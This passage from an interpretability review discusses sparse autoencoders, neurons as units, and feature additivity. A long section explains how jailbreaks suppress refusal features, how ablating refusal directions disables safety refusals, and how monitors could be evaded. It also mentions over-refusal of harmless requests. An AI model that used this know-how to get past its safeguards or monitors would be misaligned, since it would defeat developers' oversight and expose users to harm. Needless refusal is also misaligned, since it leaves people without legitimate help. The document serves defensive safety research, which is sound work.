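Bal's own experiments use a toy model whose true features are known. The model had to squeeze 32 artificial features into eight dimensions, and it learned to represent 22 of them well and dropped the other ten. Bal trained SAEs with 128 entries on its activations. A true feature counted as recovered if some entry lay almost along the same line, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.90, ignoring the sign. (Cosine similarity is 1 for identical directions, 0 for directions at right angles and −1 for opposite ones.)

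The SAE with the smallest reconstruction error was the worst at finding the true features. When Bal allowed 13 active entries per input, the error was about 34 times smaller than with four, but the SAE recovered only 11 percent of the 22 features on average, while the SAE with four active entries recovered all of them. An SAE with enough active entries can reconstruct an activation accurately from the wrong features, so a small error is poor evidence that a feature list is correct.

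A large leftover is ambiguous too, because features may be missing from the dictionary or the SAE may have found them but understated their strength. In an SAE trained with the usual penalty on total strength, Bal kept the same features active and readjusted only their strengths. This raised the strengths by 22.5 percent on average and removed 91 percent of the error, so most of that leftover came from understated strengths.

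Bal then tested whether the matching entry for each true feature was active when that feature was present. In the better SAE, two of the 22 entries stayed at zero in all 500 samples, even though their directions matched the true features with similarities above 0.999. This happened because the toy model had used superposition to store some features in pairs that pointed in opposite directions, and the SAE had learned one entry for the line each pair shared. Since an SAE's strengths are never negative, that entry was active for only one feature of the pair.

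Ablating such an entry has no effect on the second feature, because there is nothing to remove. But when Bal steered with the same entry in the negative direction, the second feature's output rose 200 to 310 times as much as the other outputs moved. An auditor who relied on ablation would therefore conclude that the entry was unrelated to the second feature, even though steering in both directions would show a connection.

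According to the paper's abstract, up to 77 percent of the features that met the 0.90 standard in the worse SAE had no causal effect. But that figure (17 of 22) counts the best available match for every feature, however poor, and Bal identifies only one of the 17 in the text as having met the standard. When Bal retrained the SAEs with stricter control over the computation, 18 features in the worse SAE met the standard, and three of them (17 percent) had no causal effect.

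Bal also audited a published SAE for GPT-2 on 83 concepts, using eight prompts with each concept and eight without it. Even by a looser standard of 0.5, only seven concepts had a match. One of those matches was inert, but seven are too few to estimate how often that happens. A single dictionary entry was the closest match for eight concepts, including astronomy, cryptography and law. Bal cannot yet say whether this is due to the dictionary or to the rough method used to locate the concepts. The experiments challenge the completeness and description premises, but not the composition premise, because none of them tested how features interact when they are active together.

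Labels can look convincing even when a network has learned nothing. In 2009, researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. A standard analysis found brain regions that appeared to predict the emotions in the pictures, because it made many comparisons without correcting for chance. Meloux, Dirupo and colleagues (2025), in *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, point out that SAEs and several other methods can likewise produce plausible explanations of networks whose weights are still random. Text itself has structure, and a random network may preserve enough of it for an SAE to find. Features of trained models can still be real. Claude 3 Sonnet's Golden Gate Bridge feature, for example, had an obvious effect on its answers. But if labels for a random network score nearly as well as labels for a trained one, a good average score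 is weak evidence that the labels describe what the trained model computes. Meloux and colleagues recommend testing each explanation against explicit alternatives and reporting how uncertain it is.

### The case for neurons

All these problems arise because a second network chooses the units. In the autumn of 2026, several researchers argued that auditors could do without it. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, an essay from the interpretability company Goodfire, Cammarata contends that the field misread the early evidence for superposition and that a model's own neurons are its interpretable units. He helped find some of that evidence in 2019, when he and Chris Olah found a circuit in an image model in which a car feature seemed to spread into unrelated dog neurons, as though it were stored there for later layers to recover. Cammarata now says that nothing in the network uses that combination.

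On this view, most neurons that seem to do several unrelated jobs started with one job and extended it. For example, a neuron that responded to the letters "iy" came to respond to "diy" and then to "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". A neuron's positive and negative activations can do different things, and each sign is called a pole. From preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B, an open language model, Cammarata estimates that about 90 percent of poles have one main job, about 7 percent have two related jobs, and between 2 and 4 percent remain unexplained. By contrast, in 2023 Bricken and colleagues scored the median neuron of a small model 0 out of 14 for interpretability. Cammarata attributes the change to better tools and newer models, but calls the essay a working hypothesis and notes that the percentages depend on how one treats weak activations and what one counts as a single thing.

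A companion paper, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), gives more detailed measurements for Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token through only a few of its many subnetworks, called experts. Setting the weakest 92.2 percent of the neuron activations in those experts to zero raised the model's prediction error, or loss, by only 2.9 percent. AI agents then wrote descriptions of what individual neurons do. Given a neuron's description, a judge model could tell text that activates the neuron from random text with 95 percent accuracy. Simulating the neuron from its description repaired 73 percent of the repairable damage from ablating it. The agents could also write text that activated neurons more strongly than any text in a collection of ten billion tokens.

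*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026), a post on Anthropic's Alignment Science blog, looks at both what activates a neuron and what the neuron adds to the output. One neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct is active for two seemingly unrelated questions, one about a password-cracking program and one about the author of the fourth Gospel. In both cases the neuron promotes the word "John", as in John the Ripper and John the Evangelist. An automated description of when the neuron is active does not mention the name. In the cases that Shone and Dunlap sampled, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once about 1 percent of the time or less. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, they use neurons for detection, steering and audits.

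There is evidence on the other side. *Sparse Transformer* (2026) describes a language model built to have interpretable units, so that researchers know in advance what an analysis ought to find. An ordinary dense layer trained to imitate one of the model's sparse layers mixed about 150 of the original units in each neuron. This shows that a dense layer can do the same work with heavily mixed neurons, but not that the layers of commercial models are like that. *Neuron-Based Explanations of Neural Networks Sacrifice Completeness and Interpretability* reports that for AlexNet, an image model from 2012, explanations based on neurons were less complete and less understandable than those based on principal components, the directions along which activations vary most.

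Neurons and learned features may also be more alike than the debate suggests. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026) studies transcoders, which resemble SAEs but learn to imitate what a layer computes. Many transcoder features are effectively single neurons, and the features that differ between training runs are mostly ones that don't correspond to single neurons. Still, the paper notes that learned features have scored as more interpretable than neurons on standard tests.

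### What better units would repair

If the case for neurons holds up, the completeness premise becomes much easier to defend. A model has a fixed number of neurons, and anyone can list them all, so there is no question of whether a larger dictionary would have found more. The list would still leave out the attention heads. Tacit knowledge would also remain a difficulty, since a complete list of a model's parts need not include a separate part for each piece of knowledge.

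The description premise would also be better supported, though not yet well enough for a certificate. Telling activating text from random text is easier than predicting a neuron's response to every input. Tigges and colleagues say that some neurons have several unrelated roles, such as a Colorado neuron with a rare second role involving tornadoes. Their evidence is also strongest for strong activations. The small rise in loss shows that weak activations matter little on average, but small contributions can still add up past a threshold on an unusual input. *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, a reply to Goodfire by testingthewaters (2026), notes that one purpose of the field was to anticipate problems that arise when models are used in unexpected situations. For that purpose, the choice of prompts matters whatever units researchers study.

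Using neurons as the units would also settle the question raised by the coloured shapes, at least for a given model. Whether the model has one neuron for red triangles, or one for red and another for triangles, would depend on the model, not the SAE. The answer could still differ between models, so a harm that involves two neurons in one model might involve only one in another. Cammarata trained versions of an image model across a 300-fold range of sizes and found that a small version has one neuron for many kinds of car, while a larger version has separate neurons for specific cars.

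None of this supports the composition premise. Even if red and triangle each have a perfectly clear neuron, an auditor who checks neurons one at a time still misses the red triangle. Shone and Dunlap found that altering a few neurons is rarely enough to make a model answer a factual question wrongly. Most of the neurons that matter represent something related to the fact, so a person can work out how the model recalls it, but only by looking at them together. Tigges and colleagues likewise distinguish a neuron's several roles by its interactions with other parts of the network. *Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models* (2026) searches for sets of neurons that jointly support recurring behaviours.

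Many neurons work together on each token, and the number rises with the size of the model. In *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, inneratom-ai (2026) measured how many neurons each of 23 open models must keep per token for its loss to rise by no more than 2.9 percent. In Google's Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons kept fell from 37.9 percent in the smallest model to 21.5 percent in the largest, which fits Goodfire's picture of sparse neurons. But the number kept rose from about 14,000 to about 286,000, because the largest model has many more neurons. Checking every pair of these neurons for a single token would require about 98 million tests in the smallest model and about 41 billion in the largest.

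Much of the hope for complete feature lists began at Anthropic. Lindsey (2026) writes in *Interpretability team priorities update* that the company's interpretability team long aimed to understand models fully by breaking them into components and describing how these interact. Over the past year, the team has moved towards research that could help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months, such as monitoring models for misaligned reasoning that they don't put into words and tracing the causes of unwanted behaviour. Lindsey attributes the change mainly to the urgency of those problems, not to any finding that full decomposition is impossible.

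## Refusal and jailbreaks as the outcome of several features acting together

Developers train chat models to refuse harmful requests, and jailbreaks get around that training. Interpretability researchers have studied refusal more closely than any other safety behaviour, so they have a good deal of evidence on whether the features behind it act separately or together. Most of that evidence comes from small open models with one to nine billion parameters.

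### One refusal direction or several

In 2024, refusal looked simple. Arditi, Obeso and colleagues, in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, averaged a model's activations over harmful prompts and over harmless ones, and subtracted the second average from the first. The result is a direction that researchers can remove from the activations or add to them. If r is that direction, scaled to length 1, and h is an activation, removing the direction means replacing h with

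h − (h · r) r

where h · r is how far the activation extends along r. After this change, models that had refused harmful requests answered them. Adding the direction instead made models refuse harmless requests.

A refusal direction computed by averaging activations over prompts need not match any single feature in an SAE's dictionary, so finding one doesn't show that refusal is a single feature an auditor could find, label and protect. The direction may be a sum of many features that tend to be active together on harmful prompts, in which case removing it weakens all of them at once.

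In 2025, Wollschläger and colleagues discovered whole cones of refusal directions, according to *Minionese* (2026), a study of safety across languages. A cone contains every mixture of a few basic directions in positive amounts, so it holds infinitely many directions, any of which can control refusal. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) computed a separate direction for each of 11 kinds of refusal, including refusals on safety grounds and refusals because the model lacks an ability. The directions differed, but steering with them led to much the same trade-off between refusing harmful requests and refusing harmless ones. The paper attributes this to a core of features that all the kinds share, plus features specific to particular kinds that shape the style of the refusal. *Over-Refusal and Representation Subspaces* (2026) found that the activations for mistaken refusals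 of harmless requests spread over more dimensions than those for justified refusals.

*On the Steering Dimensionality of Refusal in Language Models* (Wang, Miehling and colleagues, 2026) measures how many directions it takes to control refusal, meaning the number beyond which more directions no longer help to cause refusals by steering or prevent them by ablation. In two small models, one direction was enough for refusals that come from safety training, and several different directions worked about equally well. But five directions did not reliably capture the refusals of a model instructed to turn down every request, even a request to explain how nuclear fission differs from fusion.

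The 2024 finding has therefore held up as a finding about control. One direction can switch safety refusals on or off, even though several features act together to produce them.

### Recognising harm and refusing

Harmful prompts differ from harmless ones both in what they ask for and in how the model is about to respond, and the averages that Arditi and colleagues compared mix these two differences. Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025) separated them in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*. They found a direction for harmfulness in the activations at the last token of the user's instruction, and a direction for refusal at the last token of the whole prompt, after the formatting that closes the user's turn. Steering along the harmfulness direction led models to treat harmless instructions as harmful, while steering along the refusal direction tended to make them refuse without changing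 their assessment of the request.

Zhao and colleagues found that some jailbreaks exploit this separation by weakening the refusal signal but leaving the harmfulness signal in place, so the model answers a request it still represents as harmful. *HARC* (2026) reports that the angle between the harmfulness and refusal directions varies with depth, and that in Llama-3.1-8B they differ most in the late layers. This may explain how such jailbreaks work, because an input can activate one direction without the other where the two are nearly at right angles.

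An auditor might test a harmfulness feature and a refusal feature separately and find that the first correctly responds to harmful requests and the second correctly makes the model refuse. But the model is safe only if activity in the first reliably leads to activity in the second, and testing them separately doesn't check that connection.

### A search for the features behind refusal

In *Beyond I'm Sorry, I Can't*, Prakash, Yeo and colleagues (2025) looked for the SAE features that refusal depends on in Gemma-2-2B-IT and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. They used 861 harmful prompts and searched in three stages.

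They first computed a refusal direction and chose the features in each layer whose directions were closest to it. For Gemma, they started with ten features per layer and added ten at a time, up to 200, until ablating them all together made the model answer the prompt. Llama's output broke down with far fewer features ablated, so its list of candidates was shorter.

Many of these candidates were probably irrelevant, so the researchers next removed the ones that made little difference. As a quick measure of refusal, they used the probability that the reply would begin with "I", as in "I'm sorry". They took random blocks of five candidates and checked how much this probability changed when they left a block out of the ablation. If it changed too little, they dropped the block. They ran the procedure with three random seeds and kept only the features that survived every time.

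Across all the prompts, 110 different features remained for Llama and 2,538 for Gemma. Ablating them made Llama answer 70 percent of the harmful prompts and Gemma 33 percent. When the researchers instead ablated equal numbers of randomly chosen active features, Llama answered none of the prompts and Gemma answered five of them.

The labels would not have helped an auditor much in finding these features. Of the 110 for Llama, 22 had labels about punctuation, four about programming, and only seven about harm, violence or safety. Another 59 fitted no clear group. Prakash and colleagues suggest that the labels may come from unsuitable example texts, or that the features may encode general grammatical structure. For a sample of features, they also recorded which types of harmful prompt activated each one, and asked three people to judge this from the feature's label and strongest examples. The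 judgments matched the recorded activations only 13 percent of the time, which is a problem for the description premise.

### Dormant features

The researchers then checked whether the features they had found were active on the relevant prompts. They found that 77 features for Llama and 1,656 for Gemma were at zero on prompts for which the search had marked them as critical. Ablating a feature that is already at zero removes nothing, yet when the researchers left these features out of the ablation, the number of prompts that Llama answered fell from about 600 to 372, and the number that Gemma answered fell from about 280 to 103.

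Prakash and colleagues' explanation is that some features are dormant while others produce refusals, and become active when those others are removed. Researchers call this the hydra effect. Prakash and colleagues tested the explanation by ablating the active features and watching the dormant ones. In Llama, 74 percent of the dormant features became active on tokens that frame the conversation, almost always on the marker that opens the text. In Gemma, turning up the dormant features on an innocent question about meditation made the model call meditation harmful and, at higher strengths, refuse to answer. Llama produced mostly garbled text with some instances of the word "no".

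A simple case shows why dormant features defeat an auditor who ablates one feature at a time. Suppose that a main feature causes refusal and that a backup becomes active only when the main feature is missing:

| Ablated | Main feature | Backup | Response to a harmful request |
|---|---|---|---|
| neither | on | off | refuses |
| main feature | off | on | refuses |
| backup | on | off | refuses |
| both | off | off | answers |

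The auditor would conclude that neither feature matters to refusal, although the model needs at least one of them to refuse. Testing all pairs of features active on the original prompt would not help, because the backup is inactive on that prompt. The auditor would have to ablate the main feature, see what became active, and ablate that too.

In the real experiment, ablating the features raised Llama's prediction error on ordinary text from 2.46 to 3.35, whereas removing only the refusal direction left it at 2.46. The larger ablation therefore damaged much besides refusal, and some dormant features may have become active because of that damage. Another SAE might also give a different list of features. Prakash and colleagues cite a finding that SAEs trained on the same data from different random starting points share only about 30 percent of their features.

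In the third stage, they looked for more features by fitting a model of how features combine, called a factorization machine. Leaving out the dormant features, it predicts whether a prompt is harmful from the strengths x of the others:

score = w₀ + the sum of wᵢxᵢ over all features + the sum of (vᵢ · vⱼ)xᵢxⱼ over all pairs

The number wᵢ is the separate contribution of feature i. To avoid learning a number for every pair, the method gives each feature a list of 20 numbers, vᵢ, and computes the interaction of two features from their lists. With 10,000 features, it learns 200,000 numbers for the interactions instead of about 50 million.

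The researchers then added the features whose lists most resembled those of the features already in their set. Ablating the larger set raised the share of prompts that Llama answered from 43 to 57 percent, and Gemma's share from 12 to 31 percent. When they instead used a purely additive model to choose the features with the largest separate weights, Llama answered only 101 of the 861 prompts (12 percent). They conclude that the features behind refusal interact in a fundamentally non-linear way.

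That comparison is weaker evidence of interaction than it looks. The factorization machine was trained to tell harmful prompts from ordinary ones, not to predict what happens when features are removed. Its search also started from features already known to matter, an advantage the additive model didn't have. The dormant features are better evidence, because the researchers changed some features and saw others change in response.

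### How jailbreaks weaken refusal features

A user cannot ablate features, so a jailbreak has to produce a similar effect through the prompt. *JailbreakLens* (2024) examined seven jailbreak strategies on five models and found that the prompts strengthened components that promote compliance and weakened those that promote refusal.

Assogba, Cortellazzi and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders are Capable LLM Jailbreak Mitigators*, studied 2,020 pairs of prompts. Each pair consisted of a plain harmful request and a jailbreak that contained the same request word for word. The researchers compared each SAE feature's activity on the shared words and ranked the features by how consistently their activity rose or fell between the two prompts.

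In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, all of the top 25 features were weaker under the jailbreak, and only six were active on any of the jailbroken training samples. The highest-ranked feature had a label about legal limits on free speech, which is at least related to refusal. But others among the top six had labels about web links, musicians, health drinks and Java programming, and an auditor would probably have judged those features harmless.

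The comparison covers only the words of the request, so it leaves out any features that the rest of the jailbreak activates, such as those for fiction or role-play. It therefore cannot show that jailbreaks work by suppression alone. A jailbreak also moves the request to a later position in the prompt, which may account for some of the change.

Steering provides evidence that the features matter. Assogba and colleagues pushed the selected features back towards their levels on plain requests, and all four models they tested became safer, even against types of attack they had not used to select the features. In one test, an attacking AI rewrote its prompt up to twenty times based on the model's answers. Llama's safety score in this test rose from 0.17 to 0.32 with little loss of usefulness, and to 0.89 with a large loss. Robust protection often required steering tens or hundreds of features.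 The researchers suggest that some earlier attempts to defend models with SAE features did poorly because they used only a handful and chose them by label.

*Don't Judge an LLM Only by Its Activations* (Swain and Dutta, 2026) investigates what suppresses such features. It uses transcoders instead of SAEs, and about 99 percent of a transcoder's features are inactive on any given prompt. Usually this is because nothing in the prompt activates them, but a feature can also be inactive because other features suppress it. If the prompt pushes a feature up by 5 and other active features push it down by 6, it stays at zero. An auditor who looks only at active features cannot tell it apart from a feature that is irrelevant to the prompt.

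To find suppressed features that matter for safety, the researchers multiplied three quantities: how strongly refused prompts push a feature to activate, how strongly other features suppress it, and how often ablating it turns a refusal into a harmful answer. This score can mislead because the first two quantities are relative to an average, so two below-average values also multiply to a positive number. Some high-scoring features in Gemma-3-4B are below average on both. The direct measurements are therefore more informative than the ranking.

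For each of five models, Swain and Dutta ablated 50 candidate features one at a time, on prompts that the model had refused. Ablating the feature turned at least one refusal into a harmful answer for between 78 and 100 percent of the candidates, and ablating the most important one did so in 82.5 percent of trials. The researchers then had an attacking AI reword refused prompts, without changing what they asked for, until the model complied. In Qwen3-8B, the activity of one safety feature fell from 44.1 to 19.9 on average while the suppression acting on it more than tripled. In Qwen3-1.7B, the activity of another safety feature fell from 59.6 to 11.9 as its suppression quadrupled.

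Four of the ten features tracked in Qwen3-8B became more active under the jailbreak rather than less. In Gemma-3-4B, the feature whose ablation had the greatest effect also became slightly more active, so a feature can be essential to refusal even if an attack does not suppress it.

The rewritten prompts differed from the originals in many ways, so the researchers also tested suppression with the prompt unchanged. They took the features that suppress a given safety feature and multiplied their activity by eight. The safety feature's activity fell by 42 percent on average, and 29 percent of refusals became harmful answers. Doing the same to randomly chosen features from the same layers reduced the safety feature's activity by 6 percent and changed 5 percent of refusals. The suppressing features may be quite ordinary. In the researchers' illustration, storytelling features suppress a safety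 feature when a harmful request is written as fiction.

### Why restoring one feature seldom restores refusal

Swain and Dutta tested whether restoring one safety feature suppressed by a jailbreak would make Gemma-2-2B refuse again. Working with ten features, they set a feature's activity on each jailbroken prompt back to its level on the original, refused prompt. The model refused again in only 27 of 182 cases. They conclude that refusal behaves like a conjunction spread over several features, so losing one can be enough to stop it, but restoring one does not make up for the loss of the others.

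This seems to conflict with the dormant features that Prakash and colleagues found, since a model with backups should still refuse after losing one feature. The two studies used different models, prompts and kinds of feature, and nobody has yet reconciled them. But both patterns can occur in one mechanism. Suppose that refusal requires both recognising harm and deciding to decline, and that only recognition has a backup. Ablating the main recognition feature changes nothing because the backup takes over, but ablating the decision feature stops the refusal. If a jailbreak suppresses all three features, restoring only one does not bring the refusal back.

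In this example, an auditor who only ablated single features would miss the role of recognition, and one who only restored single features after a jailbreak would miss the role of all three. Both would have to test combinations or know the circuit well enough to predict the results. It is uncertain how far this applies to the largest models, since Swain and Dutta studied models of up to eight billion parameters and used only one jailbreak method.

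### A jailbreak in which the parts came together too late

Lindsey and colleagues traced a single jailbreak in Claude 3.5 Haiku using an attribution graph, which shows how features active on one prompt contribute to later features and to the output. Researchers build the graph from a replacement model, in which more interpretable components replace parts of the original model (*Circuit Tracing*).

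The jailbreak hid the name of a weapon in a word puzzle and asked the model to solve the puzzle and explain how to make the weapon. Claude 3.5 Haiku refuses such a request when the weapon is named directly. Given the puzzle, it wrote the name and began to give instructions before it stopped and refused.

According to the graph, separate groups of features computed separate pieces of the name, and each group influenced the output directly. The model did not combine the pieces into the idea of a weapon before the name appeared in its answer, so nothing activated the features that respond to dangerous requests. Once the name was in the text, the model still had to connect it with the rest of the request, which was to explain how to make the weapon. By then it had started a sentence, and its tendency to produce grammatical and consistent text led it to finish that sentence before refusing.

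When asked about bleach and ammonia, the same model combined the two harmless parts in time and refused correctly. In the jailbreak, the model had not yet formed the combination that the safeguard needed to detect, so the safeguard failed without any feature having to suppress it.

The study covers one prompt and one model, and Prakash and colleagues note that it does not reach a definitive explanation. Attribution graphs also leave out inactive features. Swain and Dutta point out that *Circuit Tracing* mentions this limitation, and that a suppressed feature's inactivity may be exactly what explains a model's response.

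### Why a search for bad features can come up empty

A model's harmful answers rely on much of the same knowledge of chemistry, computing or persuasion as its harmless ones. A jailbreak can produce a harmful answer by weakening or delaying refusal, without activating any feature that an auditor would call bad. An auditor who inspected every feature active on the jailbroken prompt might find only features for storytelling, formatting and the subject of the request.

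The auditor could instead list the features that ought to be active on harmful requests and check that they are. This would catch some failures that a search for bad features misses, but the list would be hard to write because labels are a poor guide and backup features stay inactive until something else fails. Different kinds of harmful request also seem to involve different features. In Gemma-2-2B, Swain and Dutta found one feature that mattered mainly for requests to reveal confidential information, and another that mattered mainly for short commands to do something harmful. Ablating these specialised features had more effect than ablating a feature that covered almost every kind of harm, perhaps because fewer other features did the same job.

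The auditor also can't simply collect the features that point along the refusal direction, as Prakash and colleagues did in their first stage. In Qwen3-8B, the features that Swain and Dutta scored highest tended to point away from it. When they ranked ten features by how closely each matched the refusal direction, only one of the top five was a feature that jailbreaks suppressed, compared with four of the top five under their own score. Ten features are a small sample, and the direction was a better guide in Gemma-2-2B, but an auditor would not know in advance which kind of model they were inspecting.

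Strengthening one refusal feature can make a model refuse safe requests as well as unsafe ones. In *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders*, He, Wang and colleagues (2026) steered Qwen3-4B with a single feature that they had linked to refusal. On one set of test prompts, the refusal rate rose from 69 to 95 percent for unsafe requests, but also from 3 to 52 percent for safe ones. Steering with a randomly chosen feature instead cut refusals of unsafe requests to about 2 percent. This may not mean that almost any feature can disable the safeguard, because the researchers counted refusals by searching for stock phrases such as "I'm sorry". If the random feature made the model produce nonsense, that would have counted as a failure to refuse.

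### Monitoring the harmfulness signal

If a model's internal signal of harmfulness persists during a jailbreak, developers could monitor it directly and block the answer even when the model does not refuse. This is the most promising defense of feature-level methods because it does not require a complete account of refusal. Zhao and colleagues used this signal to build a monitor called Latent Guard. Across different jailbreak methods, it performed as well as or better than Llama Guard 3 8B, a separate model trained to detect unsafe content. They also found that retraining a model to accept harmful instructions had little effect on the signal.

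Jiao, Liu and colleagues point out in *LLM Safety From Within* that leading guard models use only the final layer and so ignore safety-relevant features in earlier ones. Their detector, SIREN, identifies safety-related neurons in many layers and combines them, without changing the model. They report that it substantially outperforms existing guard models.

However, *HARC* reports that some classes of jailbreak suppress the refusal direction while others suppress the harmfulness direction, so a monitor that reads only the harmfulness direction could miss the second kind. It could also miss the word puzzle if it checked only the prompt, since the dangerous idea formed only as Claude 3.5 Haiku wrote its answer. A monitor would have to read the model's activations during the answer as well. *HARC* extended its measurements to that stage in the expectation that recognition of harm might persist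 there even after a jailbreak had got past refusal.

A monitor's measured performance also depends heavily on the choice of test prompts. The factorization machine of Prakash and colleagues reached 98 percent accuracy, but it only had to separate blatantly harmful requests from everyday instructions. Swain and Dutta used a more varied collection of 86,157 prompts, many of them adversarial. They measured how often a randomly chosen harmful prompt that the model had refused scored higher than a randomly chosen benign one, so guessing would give 50 percent. The 2024 refusal direction scored 55 percent in Gemma-2-2B and 45 percent in Qwen3-8B, while a detector that combined measurements of 50 features scored 79 and 72 percent. These results do not cover the separate harmfulness direction of Zhao and colleagues, which might do better.

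Even a detector that made few errors on such a collection would not be enough to certify the model as safe, because attackers choose their prompts and can keep trying until one evades it. To certify a model with a monitor attached, a developer would have to show that no input in the stated range can both suppress refusal and hide the harm from the monitor.

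## How nearly the effects of features add up

If the effects of features added up, an auditor who had measured each one could predict the effect of any combination without testing it. The backups and suppression behind refusal show that effects do not always add up, but they might still nearly do so most of the time. Ma and colleagues measured how nearly they add up in seven open language models.

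### Measuring the departure from additivity

The researchers take one prompt, pick the 16 most strongly active SAE features at a single layer and token, and subtract the contributions of some of them. They leave everything else unchanged, including the weaker features and whatever the SAE failed to capture, so if they subtract nothing, the model behaves exactly as it did before. They then run the remaining layers and record one number, such as how much higher the model scores the right name than a wrong one.

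Sixteen features have 65,536 subsets, too many to run for every prompt, so the researchers draw 384 at random, with each feature equally likely to be kept or removed. They fit an additive formula to 256 of the results and test its predictions on the other 128. The formula has 17 numbers, a constant and one effect per feature. A second formula adds a term for each of the 120 pairs of features.

They call their measure of a formula's failure the SAE additivity residual, or SAR:

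SARᵣ = (average squared error of the best formula of order r) / (variance of the output)

A formula of order r can include the effects of single features and interactions among up to r features. The error and the variance are both averages over all subsets. If SAR₁ is 0.05, adding up single effects accounts for 95 percent of the variation in the output, and interactions account for the other 5 percent.

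The two truth tables from earlier show how this works:

| Feature 1 | Feature 2 | AND | Best additive prediction | Exclusive-or | Best additive prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| off | off | 0 | −1/4 | 0 | 1/2 |
| on | off | 0 | 1/4 | 1 | 1/2 |
| off | on | 0 | 1/4 | 1 | 1/2 |
| on | on | 1 | 3/4 | 0 | 1/2 |

For AND, the best additive formula is −1/4 plus 1/2 for each feature that is on. It is off by 1/4 in every case, so its average squared error is 1/16. The output is 1 in one of the four cases, so its variance is 3/16 and SAR₁ is 1/3. For exclusive-or, the best additive formula always predicts 1/2. The average squared error and the variance are both 1/4, so SAR₁ is 1. Adding a term for the pair makes either formula exact, so SAR₂ is 0 for both.

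Ma and colleagues prove that when each feature stays or goes independently with even odds, the residual consists of interactions and nothing else:

SARᵣ × variance = the sum, over every group B of more than r features, of (1/4)^|B| × (average interaction of B)²

Here |B| is the number of features in the group, and the average is over all settings of the other features. For exclusive-or, the interaction is 0 − 1 − 1 + 0 = −2, and (1/4)² × (−2)² gives 1/4, the same squared error as before. A pair's interaction can average to zero because its sign depends on other features. SAR₁ still accounts for this interaction, because the pair and those features form a larger interacting group that the sum includes.

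### Results for six ordinary tasks

The main experiments used Gemma-3 4B, Mistral-7B and Llama-3.1 8B on six tasks, none of which concerns safety: copying a name, making a verb agree with its subject, choosing a gendered pronoun, recalling a fact, working out who received an object, and comparing numbers.

In one fairly late layer of each model, the median SAR₁ ranged from 0.015 to 0.082, so additive formulas explained roughly 92 to 98 percent of the variation. The median was above zero in all 57 combinations of model, layer and task that the researchers tried. As a check, they measured an output that depends on the activation only through scaling and adding, and its residual was zero to within rounding error. The departures from additivity are therefore real, though many are small.

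Even when the residual is small, the additive formula can wrongly predict whether removing a set of features would raise or lower the output. It was wrong for between 4.5 and 12.9 percent of the sets, depending on the model and the task. With pair terms, the range was 2.3 to 10.7 percent.

Adding pair terms also improved the formula's ranking of the subsets by their output. The average correlation between the predicted and actual rankings rose from 0.978 to 0.996, and it improved in all 18 combinations of model and task. The improvement was not only due to having more numbers to adjust, because replacing the 120 pair terms with 120 randomly chosen terms for triples made the rankings less accurate in every case.

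To test whether SAE features are especially suited to an additive description, Ma and colleagues randomly blended the 16 contributions into 16 new pieces that spanned the same space and had the same total. They then repeated the experiment, keeping or removing these pieces instead. The SAE features had the lower residual in all 18 comparisons, though two were close to ties. For verb agreement in Mistral-7B, for example, the median residual was 0.022 with SAE features and 0.120 with random blends. This is evidence that SAE features are better units for an auditor than arbitrary directions, but the comparison doesn't show whether neurons would be better still.

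### Layers, numbers of features and strength

How nearly the effects add up depends heavily on the layer. In the earliest layers sampled, SAR₁ was between 0.11 and 0.32, and pairs accounted for as little as a third of it. Later layers usually had smaller residuals, partly because less of the model remained to be run. The random blends showed much the same trend. Llama-3.1 8B was an exception. When it copied a name, SAR₁ was 0.045 at layer 21 but 0.256 at layer 27, so an auditor who measured only layer 21 would have thought the model much more additive than it is at layer 27.

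Attention heads may follow a different pattern. *ProxySPEX* (Butler, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) removed sets of heads from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and measured the model's accuracy on history questions. Interactions between heads, especially those in the same layer, mattered more in the deeper layers. This is a reason not to assume that effects in late layers add up in general, though it doesn't contradict the results for SAE features, because the study removed different components and measured a different output.

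Residuals also grow with the number of features. When Gemma-3 1B compared numbers, SAR₁ rose from 0.046 with six features to 0.087 with 20. It is unknown whether the residual would keep growing as the count approached the few hundred features that can be active on one token in a large model.

The effects of features add up more closely when the changes are smaller. When Ma and colleagues subtracted only half of each contribution, SAR₁ fell in eight of nine comparisons. This is expected, because the later layers respond almost linearly to a small enough change.

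An SAE's reconstruction error is a poor measure of how additive its features are. In a comparison of six SAEs for the same layer of Gemma-3 1B on three tasks, how accurately an SAE reconstructed an activation had almost no relation to how often the additive formula got the direction of a change wrong. SAR₁ predicted these errors better, with correlations between 0.27 and 0.43.

The exact sizes of the residuals are less certain than the comparisons between them. A formula fitted to a limited number of subsets is a little worse than the best possible formula, and the published figures include that extra error. This error matters more for the pairwise formula, which has 137 numbers to fit. When the researchers fitted it to 256 subsets instead of 224, its residual changed by about 21 percent, but its rankings hardly changed.

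### The same feature on another prompt

Ma and colleagues fit a separate formula for each prompt. Even if the features' effects added up perfectly on each prompt, an auditor could not use measurements from old prompts to predict the combined effect on a new one unless each feature had about the same effect on the old and new prompts.

In *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions*, Hoang, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026) ablated the same feature of Gemma-2-2B in many contexts and recorded how the model's scores for all possible next tokens changed. Each result can be drawn as an arrow in a space with one dimension per token. If a feature always had the same effect, its arrows would all point the same way.

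Few features behaved like this. The effects of features tied to a fixed piece of information, such as which country a city is in, stayed within a small set of directions more often than those of features that help with an operation, such as copying a word from earlier in the prompt. That set usually included more than one direction. The effects of copying and rule-following features were mostly scattered, as one would expect if the word they promote changes with the prompt.

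These features do matter to the model. In one task, the prompt assigned arbitrary labels to groups of words, and the model had to give the right label. Ablating nine features together cut its accuracy from 100 to 18 percent, whereas ablating nine random features with similar activity left it at 94 percent on average. A feature can therefore be important and clearly described but have no fixed effect that an auditor could measure once and reuse. This is a problem for the coverage premise as well as for additivity.

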